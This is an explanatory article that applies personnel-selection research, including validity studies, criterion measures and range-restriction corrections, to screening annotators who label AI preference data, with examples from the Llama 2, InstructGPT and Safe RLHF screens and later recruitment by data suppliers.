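# Work-sample tests and personnel selection research applied to hiring data annotators

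## Hiring tests and the people who label AI preference data

Personnel selection is the branch of industrial-organizational psychology (the study of people at work) that deals with choosing among job applicants. For about a century, its researchers have tested applicants, tracked how those hired performed, and worked out which tests predicted their performance. One of the older kinds is the work-sample test, a standardized test in which applicants perform selected tasks from the job, such as typing a letter or finding the fault in an engine.

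AI developers face a similar hiring decision. To turn a language model into a usable assistant, they pay annotators to compare the model's answers and record which one is better. Each recorded choice between two or more answers to the same prompt is a preference label. Developers have used tests to choose annotators since at least 2022, and some of those tests closely resemble work samples. Hardly anyone has published evidence on whether these tests work. Most of the relevant findings come from studies of crowd workers doing simpler labeling, people who judge for a living, such as essay graders, and employees in ordinary jobs. How far those findings apply to annotators depends a good deal on what annotators do.

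### From a preference label to a reward model

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta collected preference data for its openly released family of language models of the same name. An annotator wrote a prompt, read answers from two variants of the model, and picked the better one according to written criteria. The annotator then marked how strong the preference was, on a four-step scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure". Meta used separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety because instructions for making a bomb can be both helpful and unsafe. It collected the labels in weekly batches, for a total of more than 1.4 million comparisons.

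Some developers ask for a ranking instead of a single choice. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had annotators rank between four and nine answers to each prompt for InstructGPT, an OpenAI model described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. A ranking of four answers contains six pairwise choices, and a ranking of nine contains 36, so one careless ranking can add many bad labels to the data.

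People can't score every answer a model will ever produce. Developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, on the preference labels. Its input is a prompt and an answer, and its output is a single number. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, a project at Peking University, set out the usual formula, which goes back to a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Let d be the score of the answer the annotator chose minus the score of the answer the annotator rejected. The reward model's probability for that choice is

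P = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% probability of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's probability to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible, with a penalty of −log P for each label, where P is the probability of the annotator's choice. Suppose the reward model already scores one answer two points higher. The penalty is about 0.13 if the annotator chose that answer and 2.13 if the annotator chose the other, which is about 17 times larger. A mistaken label on an easy pair therefore changes the reward model much more than a correct one does.

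In the last step, reinforcement learning, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model toward answers that score well. Annotators never see most of these answers, so their judgment affects this step only through the reward model, which also picks up their habits and blind spots. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early paper on the method, warned that training rewards a model for exploiting quirks of the labeling process. It also called evaluating a model with the same people who labeled its training data "perilous", because a good result would show that the model had fitted their judgments, but not whether those judgments captured what the researchers cared about.

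Some pairs are also much harder to label than others. When Touvron and colleagues tested their helpfulness reward model on labels it had not seen, it matched the annotators on 81% of the pairs they had marked "significantly better" but only 55% of the "negligibly better" pairs, where random guessing would get 50%. The annotators also agreed with one another more often on the clearer pairs. The 2019 paper reported that its comparisons had no unambiguous right answers, and that low agreement complicated quality control for Scale AI, the company that supplied the annotators. Anyone testing applicants for this job has the same problem, because someone has to decide which answers the test will count as correct.

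### How selection research works

A selection study starts with a job analysis, in which the researcher lists the job's tasks and which of them matter most. For an annotator, the list might include reading two long answers closely, checking a date, applying a guideline on medical advice, and staying equally careful throughout the week.

The researcher then chooses predictors, which are measures taken before hiring and used to choose among applicants. They include interviews, university degrees, work samples and tests of general cognitive ability, which is what diverse tests of reasoning, verbal and numerical skill measure in common. Ideally the employer hires people with a wide spread of scores, but few employers agree to that because it means hiring some applicants who scored poorly.

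The criterion is the measure of later performance, taken after some months, that the predictor is supposed to forecast. For a salesperson, it might be sales or a supervisor's rating. For an annotator, the usual candidate is an agreement rate, which is the share of items on which the annotator's label matches a stated reference, such as the labels of researchers, experts or peers. Employers can measure it by mixing gold items, whose answers they have fixed in advance, into the ordinary work.

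The final step is to correlate the two sets of scores. This correlation, called the predictor's validity, ranges from −1 to 1, where 0 means the test has no straight-line relation to later performance and 1 means it predicts performance perfectly. A validity of 0.3 is realistic for a decent hiring method, but it is easy to misread as close to useless because squaring it gives 0.09, meaning the test accounts for 9% of the variation in performance.

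A validity of 0.3 looks better when expressed as hiring results. If test scores and later performance both follow the usual bell curve, and an employer hires the higher-scoring 50 of 100 applicants, about 30 of those hired will be in the better half of performers, compared with 25 if the employer chose at random. Between two applicants, the one with the higher score will be the better performer about 60% of the time. A more selective employer gains more. If it hires only the top fifth of scorers, their average performance will be around the 66th percentile of the applicant pool. Such a test therefore improves the workforce noticeably, but an employer using it will still misjudge many people, including some rejected applicants who would have done very well.

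The raw correlation from a study is usually too low, for two reasons. First, the criterion contains error, since supervisors are inconsistent and a handful of gold items is a small sample of anyone's work. Second, the study normally includes only people who were hired, whose test scores are bunched near the top. Selection researchers call this range restriction. Operational validity is the correlation after correction for error in the criterion and, where justified, for range restriction. The benefit of using a test also depends on the selection ratio, which is the share of applicants the employer accepts.

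### The Llama 2, InstructGPT and Safe RLHF screens

The developers of these three models published their annotator screens in enough detail to compare them with ordinary hiring tests. The screens are historical examples from 2022 and 2023. The models are long out of date, and the companies may have changed their methods completely since then.

Meta's was the longest. Touvron and colleagues described four tests.

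| Test | What the candidate did | Pass mark | Nearest kind of hiring test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Timed sections on grammar, reading comprehension and writing style, 50 minutes in total | 90% on the first section, then an average score of 4 on the other two | Basic skills test, overlapping with tests of verbal ability |
| 2 | 42 questions covering sensitive topics, answer ranking and two pieces of answer writing | 80% agreement with Meta's criteria, and 4 out of 5 on the writing | Part situational judgment test, part short work sample |
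| 3 | 31 questions: grading answers, and ranking different answers to the same prompt | Agreement with the team on more than 26 questions | Work-sample test of judging |
| 4 | Writing answers to at least 6 of 18 prompts | Average score above 4 | Work-sample test of writing |

A situational judgment test describes a situation from the job and asks the applicant which response is best. The questions on sensitive topics resemble one, but they also check whether the candidate has learned Meta's guidelines, which selection researchers would call testing job knowledge.

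The 31-question test comes closest to the work of preference labeling. Anyone can count the errors in a typing test, but Meta built its answer key from responses by members of its own team, and candidates passed by agreeing with them. A high score alone therefore can't show whether a candidate read carefully or had the same tastes as the people who wrote the key.

The writing tests are harder to justify for people who only compare answers. Meta used one assessment for all its data collection, which included writing model answers from scratch as well as choosing between them. Its preference annotators had to write prompts, so some writing skill was relevant. But most of their job was judging answers, and a candidate who did that well but wrote clumsily would have failed. The likely advantage of using a single assessment was that Meta could move the same people between tasks.

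Touvron and colleagues did not compare test scores with later labels in their report, so it doesn't show whether the tests picked good annotators. They did observe that different annotation vendors led to "markedly different" performance in the finished model. This suggests that who does the work matters, but the remark was about written answers rather than preference labels, and vendors differ in pay, training and management as well as in whom they hire.

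OpenAI's screen for InstructGPT was about a year older. The company drew its candidates from the freelancing site Upwork and from Scale AI, and ended up with a team of about 40. Ouyang and colleagues selected on four criteria:

- Candidates flagged sensitive text, and the researchers measured how often the flags matched their own.
- Candidates ranked several answers to real user prompts by overall quality, again for comparison with the researchers.
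- Candidates wrote answers to delicate prompts, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7.
- Candidates stated for which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech.

The flagging, ranking and writing exercises are all small work samples. The last item is a self-assessment, closer to a background questionnaire than to a test. OpenAI used soft cutoffs of 75% agreement on flagging and ranking and 6 out of 7 on the writing. The researchers made the final choice subjectively from anonymized data. Because there was no fixed rule, anyone studying the screen afterward can't reconstruct what score a person needed to get in.

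Three of the four screening criteria concerned sensitive content, but the team tagged only about 7% of the prompts used to train the reward model as sensitive. The team also told annotators labeling that data to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. By the standards of a job analysis based on task frequency, the screen gave sensitive content too much weight. Ouyang and colleagues expected some upsetting or offensive prompts from a broad public and wanted annotators who would notice them. Job analysts do give extra weight to rare tasks when mistakes on them have serious consequences, as when airlines test pilots on engine failure. Still, ranking ordinary answers made up most of the work, and only one criterion measured it.

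The Peking University screen was the simplest and has the most complete figures. Dai and colleagues hired through a local data annotation firm, which they preferred to the large international platforms because it allowed legal agreements and face-to-face meetings. Candidates had to show strong English and reach at least 90% accuracy against the research team's answer keys. The team kept 70 of roughly 200 candidates, a selection ratio of about 35%. The screen was a trial task, which is a short set of real or realistic labeling items used to decide whether to admit an annotator. Its items were gold items because their answers existed in advance.

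Checks continued after hiring. The firm's own quality staff reviewed each finished batch, and the researchers then sampled at least 10% of it and accepted the batch only if agreement reached 90%. They chose not to require complete agreement, partly because of the cost and partly because it risked building the research team's biases into the data.

So the project had data for a validity study, with an entry score for each annotator and, later, agreement figures for that annotator's batches. The appendix on the annotation team reports no attempt to relate the two. Even a careful attempt might well have led the researchers to conclude that a useful test was worthless. If the trial task had a true validity of 0.3 across all 200 candidates, range restriction alone would shrink the observed correlation to about 0.17 among the top 35%, and with 70 people a correlation that small is hard to tell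 from zero.

All three screens measure agreement with a reference group, and later overviews treat this as normal practice. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes researchers selecting the annotators who agree with them most as "super raters". *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) lists two standard criteria for screening, agreement among annotators and agreement with experts, and adds that agreement can stay low even after screening.

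### Screening in 2025 and 2026

By 2025 the large data suppliers were advertising credentials. Bloomberg's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) reported that Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing were recruiting bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors, in some cases for hundreds of dollars an hour. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) described a similar market in October 2026, with brokers including Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1.

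"You Could Be Next", Josh Dzieza's 2026 feature in The Verge and New York Magazine, is the fullest account of how these workers get hired and draws on interviews with more than 30 of them. beSpacific's *Laid-off lawyers, history PhDs, scientists now part of a miserable gig economy* excerpts the English original, and 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) carries a long Chinese translation. According to the feature, Scale AI claims to have more than 700,000 people with degrees, and Surge AI advertises experts including lawyers who argue before the Supreme Court and musicians with platinum records. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week.

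Much of the work annotators do is no longer strictly preference labeling. Dzieza's interviewees wrote ideal answers, drew up long lists of grading criteria, and invented questions that a model would fail. Others judged chatbot answers against such lists. A hiring test that suits a lawyer writing criteria for a good contract review may work poorly for someone choosing between two chatty replies, but suppliers' recruiting material tends to group all these tasks under one heading.

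Some recruiters use occupation itself as a predictor of who will do the work well. Nieman Lab's *Meet the journalists training AI models for Meta and OpenAI* (2025) reports that Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, approached reporters through LinkedIn and a university job portal. A Scale AI spokesperson said journalists do well because of their "writing and text comprehension skills". A Philadelphia reporter agreed that his research and fact-checking skills carried over directly. Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* gives a more mixed picture. A former trainer at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, found plenty of use for her reporting skills, but a journalism graduate who labeled AI-generated video for Meta said, "I feel like I'm not using journalism skills at all." These are a few people's accounts of how their work felt, and neither article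 includes a measure of how well they did it. The accounts do show why a job title is a rough predictor, since people with the same credential did quite different jobs.

Mercor adds an interview with an AI system. Fortune (2026) reported that applicants take an AI interview tailored to their field, for work that pays from $10 an hour for bilingual experts to $150 an hour for finance experts. Contrary Research describes the interviewer as a tool for structured 20-minute video assessments, though this comes from an investor's profile of the company and calls for some caution. Mercor built the tool in 2023, when it was a recruitment business. According to Dzieza, it was then matching overseas engineers with technology firms, and it turned to training data after AI developers asked it for experts. Mercor therefore built the interview before it began hiring annotators. It may have revised the interview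 heavily since, but this origin gives no reason to assume that the design was based on a job analysis of annotation.

Dzieza follows one applicant, given the pseudonym Katya, who had been a freelance journalist and then worked in content marketing. She turned on her camera and talked to an AI interviewer named Melvin, a male voice with no face, which asked specific questions about her résumé. A few weeks later she received an emailed offer that required a contract, a background check and monitoring software on her computer. Her second project involved rating chatbot conversations for tone and for how well the chatbot had followed instructions. Many of the users seemed to be people in Malaysia and Vietnam practicing English. The onboarding call began 45 minutes after she signed. Nothing in this account resembles Meta's 31-question test. Questions about a résumé can show whether an applicant's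 experience is real, but they reveal little about how the applicant will rate chatbot conversations.

Some selection also happens after hiring, and it depends heavily on speed. The workers Dzieza interviewed said that time limits tightened and demands grew as projects went on, and that managers removed people who could not keep up and brought in new recruits.

Quizzes and paid trials are harder to document for these years. Nieman Lab, the Reuters Institute and Katya's story don't mention any. Suppliers may still use them widely, but journalists writing about layoffs have little reason to ask about them. The AI laboratories have published less about their annotators than Meta and OpenAI did in 2022 and 2023. Companies in the supply chain also deliberately keep their work secret. Workers often know a project only by a code name, and their contracts forbid them to name the client even if they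 learn its identity.

Outsiders don't know what share of applicants Mercor or Scale AI accepts, how the AI interview turns an answer into a score, or whether a weak score can rule out an applicant with a strong résumé. They also don't know whether the scores predict anything. No developer or supplier appears to have published a comparison of annotators' entry scores with the quality of their later labels, for either the old screens or the new ones. Mercor, at least, should be able to make this comparison, since it interviews its applicants and other workers review what the recruits produce.

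## What counts as good performance in preference labeling

Before Mercor could check its interview scores against its recruits' labels, it would have to decide what makes a label good. A test's validity depends on which criterion it is used to predict. A timed reading test might predict how many comparisons an annotator finishes in a day but not whether the choices are right. Selection researchers use the term "criterion problem" for the difficulty of finding a measure that captures what the employer wants. This problem is unusually hard in preference labeling because often nobody can say for certain which answer was better.

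### What employers measure in ordinary jobs

Most employers rely on supervisor ratings, in which a manager scores each employee once or twice a year on qualities like quality of work, dependability and cooperation. A rating can cover parts of the job that no one counts, such as calming an angry customer. It also reflects how much the manager likes the employee and how much of the work the manager saw.

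Counts of output, such as sales made or insurance claims processed, look more objective, but a salesperson with a rich territory will outsell a better one with a poor territory, and sales figures don't show which customers were misled. Employers also record conduct, such as absence, accidents, theft and quitting. These events matter, but most are rare, and employers can record only the ones somebody notices.

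Selection researchers call a criterion deficient if it misses part of the job and contaminated if it is affected by things other than the employee's performance. Sales figures, for example, are usually both deficient and contaminated.

In annotation, comparisons per hour is an output measure, contaminated by the length of the answers and deficient because it ignores care. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI kept annotators who met minimum standards for speed and agreement with the researchers, but paid them by the hour regardless of how many comparisons they completed, which gave them less reason to rush. Conduct includes following project rules, such as the ban on language-model tools that *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes for a dataset built at Nvidia. Neither speed nor conduct shows whether an annotator chose the better answer,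 so developers nearly always use some form of agreement to judge that.

### Agreement with the researchers

The summarization study has the most detailed early figures. Its annotators compared two summaries of the same Reddit post, and the researchers judged some of the same pairs. Excluding pairs on which either side was indifferent, the agreement rate was 77% (±2 points) between annotators and researchers. Researchers agreed with each other 73% (±4 points) of the time. The margins overlap, so annotators were probably no better at matching a researcher's judgment than another researcher was.

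The 73% agreement between researchers limits how well an annotator can score. If any two researchers agree on 73% of pairs, an annotator who always chose the summary most of them favor would match a single researcher on between 73% and 84% of pairs. The figure would be 73% if the researchers were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, and 84% if they split 84 to 16 on every pair. The real annotators, at 77%, were already in that range. Annotators could not be expected to reach a 90% pass mark, like the one at Peking University, on such items. That mark is workable only if the researchers pick clearer items or settle the answers among themselves first.

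Agreement also depended heavily on the items, ranging from about 65% for the least proficient annotators on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. If an employer compares two annotators' agreement rates on different items, the difference may only reflect which items each annotator happened to get.

When the researchers discussed comparisons together, their agreement rose to about 95%. Some of the original disagreement must therefore have come from missed details or unsettled criteria, though people also give way to colleagues in conversation.

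Scoring annotators on their agreement with the researchers' labels rewards careful reading and a good sense of what the researchers want. But it also counts the researchers' mistakes as correct, so an annotator who spots a false claim that the researchers overlooked loses a point.

### Agreement with experts

An expert reference helps when the right answer depends on knowledge, as with a drug dose or a bug in a program. It helps much less when the two answers are about equally good. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, worked out why. In their model, an annotator judges a share η of the items carefully and flips a coin on the rest. Let p be the probability that a careful annotator picks the first answer, and q the probability that the expert does. The probability that the two agree is then

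1/2 + 2η(p − 1/2)(q − 1/2)

On a clear pair, where p and q are both 0.95, a careful annotator agrees with the expert 90.5% of the time, and one who flips a coin agrees 50% of the time. On a close pair, where both are 0.6, the careful annotator agrees only 52% of the time, and the coin-flipper still agrees 50%. An employer who checks close pairs therefore learns almost nothing about who is paying attention.

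Liu and colleagues used four public preference datasets to estimate how many items an expert would need to check per annotator. For three of the datasets, their optimistic bound was between 100 and 500 items. The fourth needed far fewer because most of its pairs were clear. They remark that a company able to pay for hundreds of expert checks per annotator could simply hire the experts to do the labeling. An employer can save money by checking only clear items, but those checks measure attention rather than judgment on hard cases.

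### Agreement with peers

Peer agreement is cheap to measure because it needs no answer key. But annotators score well on it by judging as their colleagues do, so five annotators who all favor the longer answer without reading it will get perfect scores.

*Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (November 2026) excluded one of its six annotators from the human reference because of low agreement with the others. The six had judged 120 pairs of answers. The excluded annotator agreed with the other five at a rate of 0.49, while those five agreed with one another at a rate of 0.56. The gap is small, and it doesn't show whether the sixth annotator was careless or perceptive. In 63% of the disagreements among the remaining five, one person called a tie and another chose an answer, so some of what looks like poor judgment may be a different threshold for calling a tie.

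Other recent figures come from different kinds of exercises. *TaP* (2025) had people compare answers to 300 prompts. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) used 16 judges with at least a master's degree, who compared long research reports after a filter removed the obviously weak ones. *SocialArena* (2026), a test of social intelligence in language models, gave its annotators four labels to choose from. Wang and colleagues collected labels from more than 6,400 people. The table lists these with the early OpenAI figures.

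| Source | Annotator's choices | Published agreement among annotators |
|---|---|---|
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Two summaries | 72% |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Ranking of several answers | 72.6% among screened annotators, 77.3% among unscreened ones |
| *TaP* | Two answers | Nearly 80% |
| *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* | Two reports | 71.4% |
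| *SocialArena* | Four labels | All three annotators agreed on 39% of items, and two of the three on 53% |
| Wang and colleagues | Six-step preference scale | Weighted kappa of 0.89, after filtering |

Figures of 39%, 57% and 71% can all describe roughly the same level of agreement. Kappa, a common correction for agreement by luck, subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then divides the result by one minus the chance figure. For the research reports, which had two options, kappa is (0.714 − 0.5) / 0.5, or about 0.43. In *SocialArena*, any two annotators agreed on about 57% of items, but random guessing among four labels would produce only 25% agreement, so kappa is 0.42.

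Kappa can also be misleading when raters give almost every item the same label. In *PairPref* (2026), two people checked 200 pairs of test materials. One accepted all of them and the other accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of the pairs, but kappa was zero because two people who accept nearly everything would agree that often by chance.

The Nvidia figure of 0.89 describes the filtered data rather than the annotators. For each item, Wang and colleagues kept the three labels that agreed best and discarded the item if even those differed by more than two steps. They credit both strict recruitment and this filtering, but the final figure doesn't show how much each contributed.

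In the InstructGPT study, unscreened annotators agreed with one another more than screened annotators did, the opposite of what one would expect if screening raised peer agreement. The comparison is weak because OpenAI hired the unscreened group to test whether the model pleased new people, not to test the screen. That group came from the same vendors but produced no training data. Still, the screen selected for agreement with researchers, which does not necessarily raise annotators' agreement with one another.

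Language models do even better on this criterion. In *TaP*, model annotators agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, which may reflect good judgment or shared biases.

### Agreement with oneself

Liu and colleagues propose a different check, in which the employer slips some items into the work twice and counts how often the annotator makes the same choice. This needs no expert, and unusual tastes don't lower an annotator's score. But an annotator who follows any fixed habit, such as always picking the longer answer, will score 100%, as will one who remembers and repeats their earlier choices.

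The method also assumes that careful people seldom contradict themselves, and *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) gives some reason to doubt this. Ten people rejudged 75 pairs after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. They chose the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 74% where they had originally called one answer "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better".

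The sample is small, so the true overall rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 79%. Counting a switch to "about the same" as a mismatch lowers the figure. The raters were paid study participants who judged answers to their own questions without detailed guidelines, and trained annotators may agree with themselves more often. But an employer who treats 70% self-agreement as proof of carelessness could dismiss people who are trying hard.

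### The accuracy of a reward model

Developers buy labels to train reward models, so the most direct criterion for an annotator's performance seems to be the quality of the resulting model. A developer could train the model with and without a given annotator's labels and see which version better predicts a separate set of choices.

Liu and colleagues explain why judging individual annotators by the results of training a model on their labels rarely works. Developers pool labels from many people, often with labels generated by AI, and the results arrive late and depend on many other factors, so one annotator's effect is too small to detect. Groups are easier to test. For InstructGPT, the researchers split their annotators into five groups and trained reward models on four at a time. These models predicted the choices of annotators they had trained on with 72.4% accuracy and those of the group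 left out with 69.6%. Most of what the models learned therefore applied to new people, and a small part was specific to the annotators in the training set.

Accuracy can also mislead, because it depends on who made the choices that the model predicts. If the annotators who labeled the test data share a habit with those who labeled the training data, the model will score well. For example, a model can easily predict the labels of annotators who always prefer the longer answer.

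In the summarization study, leaving out the labels of workers who agreed less with the researchers did not improve the reward model. Even labels that annotators had marked with low confidence were better to include than to omit. Agreement may still matter, because dropping workers also shrinks the training set, and range restriction applies here too, since the team had already screened its annotators and fired the lowest performers. The result suggests that once a team has removed its worst annotators, the data lost in a further cut on agreement may outweigh the improvement in label quality.

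### Three purposes of annotation

Which of these criteria is right depends on what the annotators are for. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, separates three purposes that developers often mix. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for the training method that uses preference labels.)

Coyne uses "extension" for the purpose of having annotators stand in for a system's designers, who don't have time to judge every case. A good annotator chooses what the designers would have chosen, and the designers can overrule any label they dislike. Agreement with researchers is therefore the natural criterion. Coyne puts InstructGPT in this category because its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences.

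Annotators may instead supply evidence, which gives the designers a reason to change their minds. An annotator needs relevant knowledge to give evidence about a fact, such as whether a dose is safe. For evidence about what a community thinks, such as whether people find a joke offensive, the developer needs a pool of annotators that resembles the community, or people who are good at judging its views. Disagreement among annotators is then part of the finding, and Coyne advises against judging them by peer agreement or by the designers' gold labels. His main example of the evidence model is Anthropic's 2022 work on a helpful and harmless assistant, in which the researchers let crowd workers interpret those two words and did not filter the workers by agreement.

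Under the third purpose, authority, annotators decide on behalf of a population, rather like a jury or a small legislature. Their choices count because of who they are rather than because they are correct. Coyne doubts that a lone annotator could have this authority. It would require a randomly chosen or representative group, and a developer that agreed to be bound by the group's decisions.

Suppose a retired pharmacist applies for annotation work. She prefers blunt answers, knows a lot about medicines, and agrees with the researchers on 70% of items. If the task is to choose the assistant's tone, which Coyne treats mainly as extension, she is a poor hire. If the task is to judge medication advice, she may be the best applicant, and some of her disagreements may be the researchers' errors. If the developer wants to know what the public finds offensive, she is one member of a sample, and her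 expertise adds little. If a representative panel is to decide whether the assistant should take a position on a disputed election, all that matters is whether she was selected in the draw. A hiring test for that panel would have little to predict beyond whether she understands the question and takes it seriously.

Coyne regards testing annotators against the designers' gold labels as a clear sign of the extension model. That is fair when the labels record the designers' taste. But a gold item whose answer comes from a drug reference tests knowledge, which would fit the evidence model well. An employer therefore needs to know where each answer in its key came from.

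### The same 25% from two causes

Take an annotator who disagrees with the researchers on 25 of every 100 items, and assume for simplicity that the researchers agree among themselves.

Suppose first that she is careless. A guess matches the researchers half the time, so 25% disagreement means she is guessing on half of the items. If her lapses come at random, she will repeat her own choice on 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5%, of repeated items. Her errors harm the reward model, but the harm is spread across many items. On a typical pair, labels like hers favor the researchers' choice three to one, which under the Bradley-Terry formula gives that answer a lead of about 1.1 points. The better answer still scores higher, but by less than it should. Adding annotators also helps, since a majority vote among three like her with independent errors would match the researchers 84% of the time.

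Suppose an annotator reads everything closely but thinks adults should get medical information without repeated advice to see a doctor. The researchers want the advice included, and this difference determines the correct label for a quarter of the items. She makes the same choice each time such an item is repeated. Her labels train the reward model to do the opposite of the researchers' policy on these questions, and adding more of her labels strengthens the effect. A majority vote among three people who share her view still matches the researchers only 75% of the time.

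Under extension, both annotators fall short. The careless one needs more time or a different job. The one who disagrees with the policy might become excellent once somebody explains it, if she is willing to apply a rule she disagrees with. If the developer wants evidence about public opinion, her view is the information it is paying for, while the careless annotator's guesses are worthless. On a panel with authority, removing her for disagreeing would amount to throwing out a vote.

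The agreement rate doesn't distinguish the two, and repeated items separate them less cleanly than the arithmetic suggests. With 40 repeats, the careless annotator could easily score between about 48% and 78%, a range that includes the 74% real people reached on their strong preferences in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. It would help more to check whether an annotator's disagreements cluster on one topic and to read her reasons. Wang and colleagues collected such reasons by having annotators justify each choice in a sentence or two.

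### Whether clear guidelines settle the matter

A developer might reply that these problems come from poor instructions. On this view, if the guidelines state exactly what a good answer is, annotators only have to apply them, so every task becomes extension and every disagreement is a mistake.

This is partly true. The researchers in the summarization study reached 95% agreement after discussing comparisons. Coyne himself suspects that vague instructions explain some of the low agreement in published work, because annotators told only to check that answers are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" can't know whose idea of harm to use. The developer is entitled to decide questions of tone, formatting and company policy, and once it sets a clear rule, a label that breaks the rule is an error rather than a difference in taste.

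But writing rules that cover the hard cases is difficult. *Omni-Reward* (2025) attached a written criterion to every item and had a small group of PhD students label them. The team threw out 23% of the samples because the criteria were too vague or too specific, and a further 15% because the annotators still could not agree on the better output. Some of those disagreements may have been careless errors or near ties, so the 15% doesn't measure differences in values, but it does show that explicit criteria leave a good deal unsettled. After re-labeling its own data, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) similarly concluded that some preferences remain ill-defined or non-universal even under a structured procedure.

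Published guidelines also lack detail on conflicts between objectives, where guidance matters most. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) surveyed the public documents behind six families of language models, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, and found that developers rarely specified which objective should take priority. Their internal guidelines may be more detailed.

Even a perfect rulebook would not make every task extension in the sense the reply requires. Under a rule to prefer the medically accurate answer, annotators must judge by the medical facts. If a researcher has those facts wrong, an annotator who agrees with the researcher has broken the rule. Coyne allows for this case, saying that designers who want labels to track an outside standard should select people who can track it. A rule about a disputed political question also cannot show that the developer was the right party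 to write it. The developer may settle the question itself, but it has then chosen extension over authority, and a high agreement rate afterward shows only that the annotators followed that choice.

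## How well hiring methods predict job performance

Researchers have measured how well hiring methods predict performance in ordinary jobs (their validity) in well over a thousand studies, most of which used a supervisor's overall rating as the measure of performance. In 1998 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter summarized the results for 19 methods in a paper that other authors had cited more than 6,500 times by 2023. Work-sample tests had the highest validity, at 0.54, followed by tests of general cognitive ability and structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same planned questions, both at 0.51.

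Sackett, Zhang and colleagues argued in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022) that many of these figures were much too high. They restated their own estimates, with a few updates, in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023).

| Method | Average observed correlation | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | Lower 80% credibility value |
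|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Biographical questionnaire with data-based scoring | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Work-sample test | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| General cognitive ability test | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Integrity test | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Situational judgment test (what one should do) | 0.20 | Not included | 0.26 | 0.13 |
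| Unstructured interview | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| Years of experience | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 |

The observed correlations are uncorrected averages from the studies behind the revised estimates. Because validity varies between workplaces, the last column gives the value it should exceed in about nine settings out of ten.

The estimates fell for several reasons. For work samples, a newer meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) replaced a 1974 review. For experience, the old figure related performance to time in the current job, but an employer choosing among applicants needs to know how performance relates to experience gained before hiring. For cognitive ability and unstructured interviews, the estimates fell mainly because Sackett and colleagues rejected a correction that earlier researchers had applied.

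The difference matters to employers, but less than the size of the controversy suggests. If a company hires the higher-scoring half of its applicants, about 34 of every 50 people hired will perform in the top half of all applicants if the test has a validity of 0.54, compared with about 30 if it has a validity of 0.33. The difference is even smaller for employers who combine methods. Sackett and colleagues averaged the validity of every possible combination of five common methods and got 0.51 with the older figures and 0.47 with the revised ones.

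### Error in supervisor ratings

Two supervisors who rate the same employee often disagree. The correlation between their ratings is the reliability of the ratings, and researchers commonly put it at about 0.60.

Suppose each rating is the sum of the employee's real performance and an error that has nothing to do with the hiring test. The error makes ratings vary more without making them any easier to predict. The observed correlation therefore equals the test's correlation with real performance multiplied by the square root of the reliability. To estimate the correlation with real performance, researchers reverse this:

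corrected r = observed r / √reliability

For work samples, dividing 0.26 by the square root of the assumed reliability, 0.60, gives about 0.34. The revised estimate in the table is 0.33 because some of the studies measured performance objectively, and the meta-analysts assumed a higher reliability of 0.80 for those.

The correction raises a test's result more when researchers assume that supervisors' ratings are less reliable. Many researchers have used a reliability of 0.52 instead of 0.60, which would raise the work-sample result to 0.36. Sackett and colleagues chose 0.60 partly because it was more cautious. Reliability also differs between jobs. A 2022 meta-analysis put it at 0.61 for non-managers but only 0.46 for managers, whose work is harder to observe. Applying the managers' figure to assessment centers, which put candidates for management through a set of job simulations, raised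 the estimate for that method from 0.29 to 0.33 without any new data on the method.

Counting output reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In a study of supermarket cashiers that Sackett and colleagues describe, the number of items a cashier scanned per minute correlated 0.80 between one week and another. Combining four weeks of data raised the reliability to 0.95.

The correction also treats anything supervisors agree on as real performance. If they all favor employees who speak confidently, their ratings will be reliable, and a test that rewards confident speech will look valid.

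### The range restriction formula

The other correction deals with the narrower range of test scores among people who were hired. Let U be the standard deviation of scores among applicants divided by the standard deviation among employees, and let r be the correlation among employees after the correction for criterion error. If the employer hired on the test alone, the estimated validity among all applicants is

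corrected r = U × r / √(1 + r² × (U² − 1))

If U is 1, the formula changes nothing.

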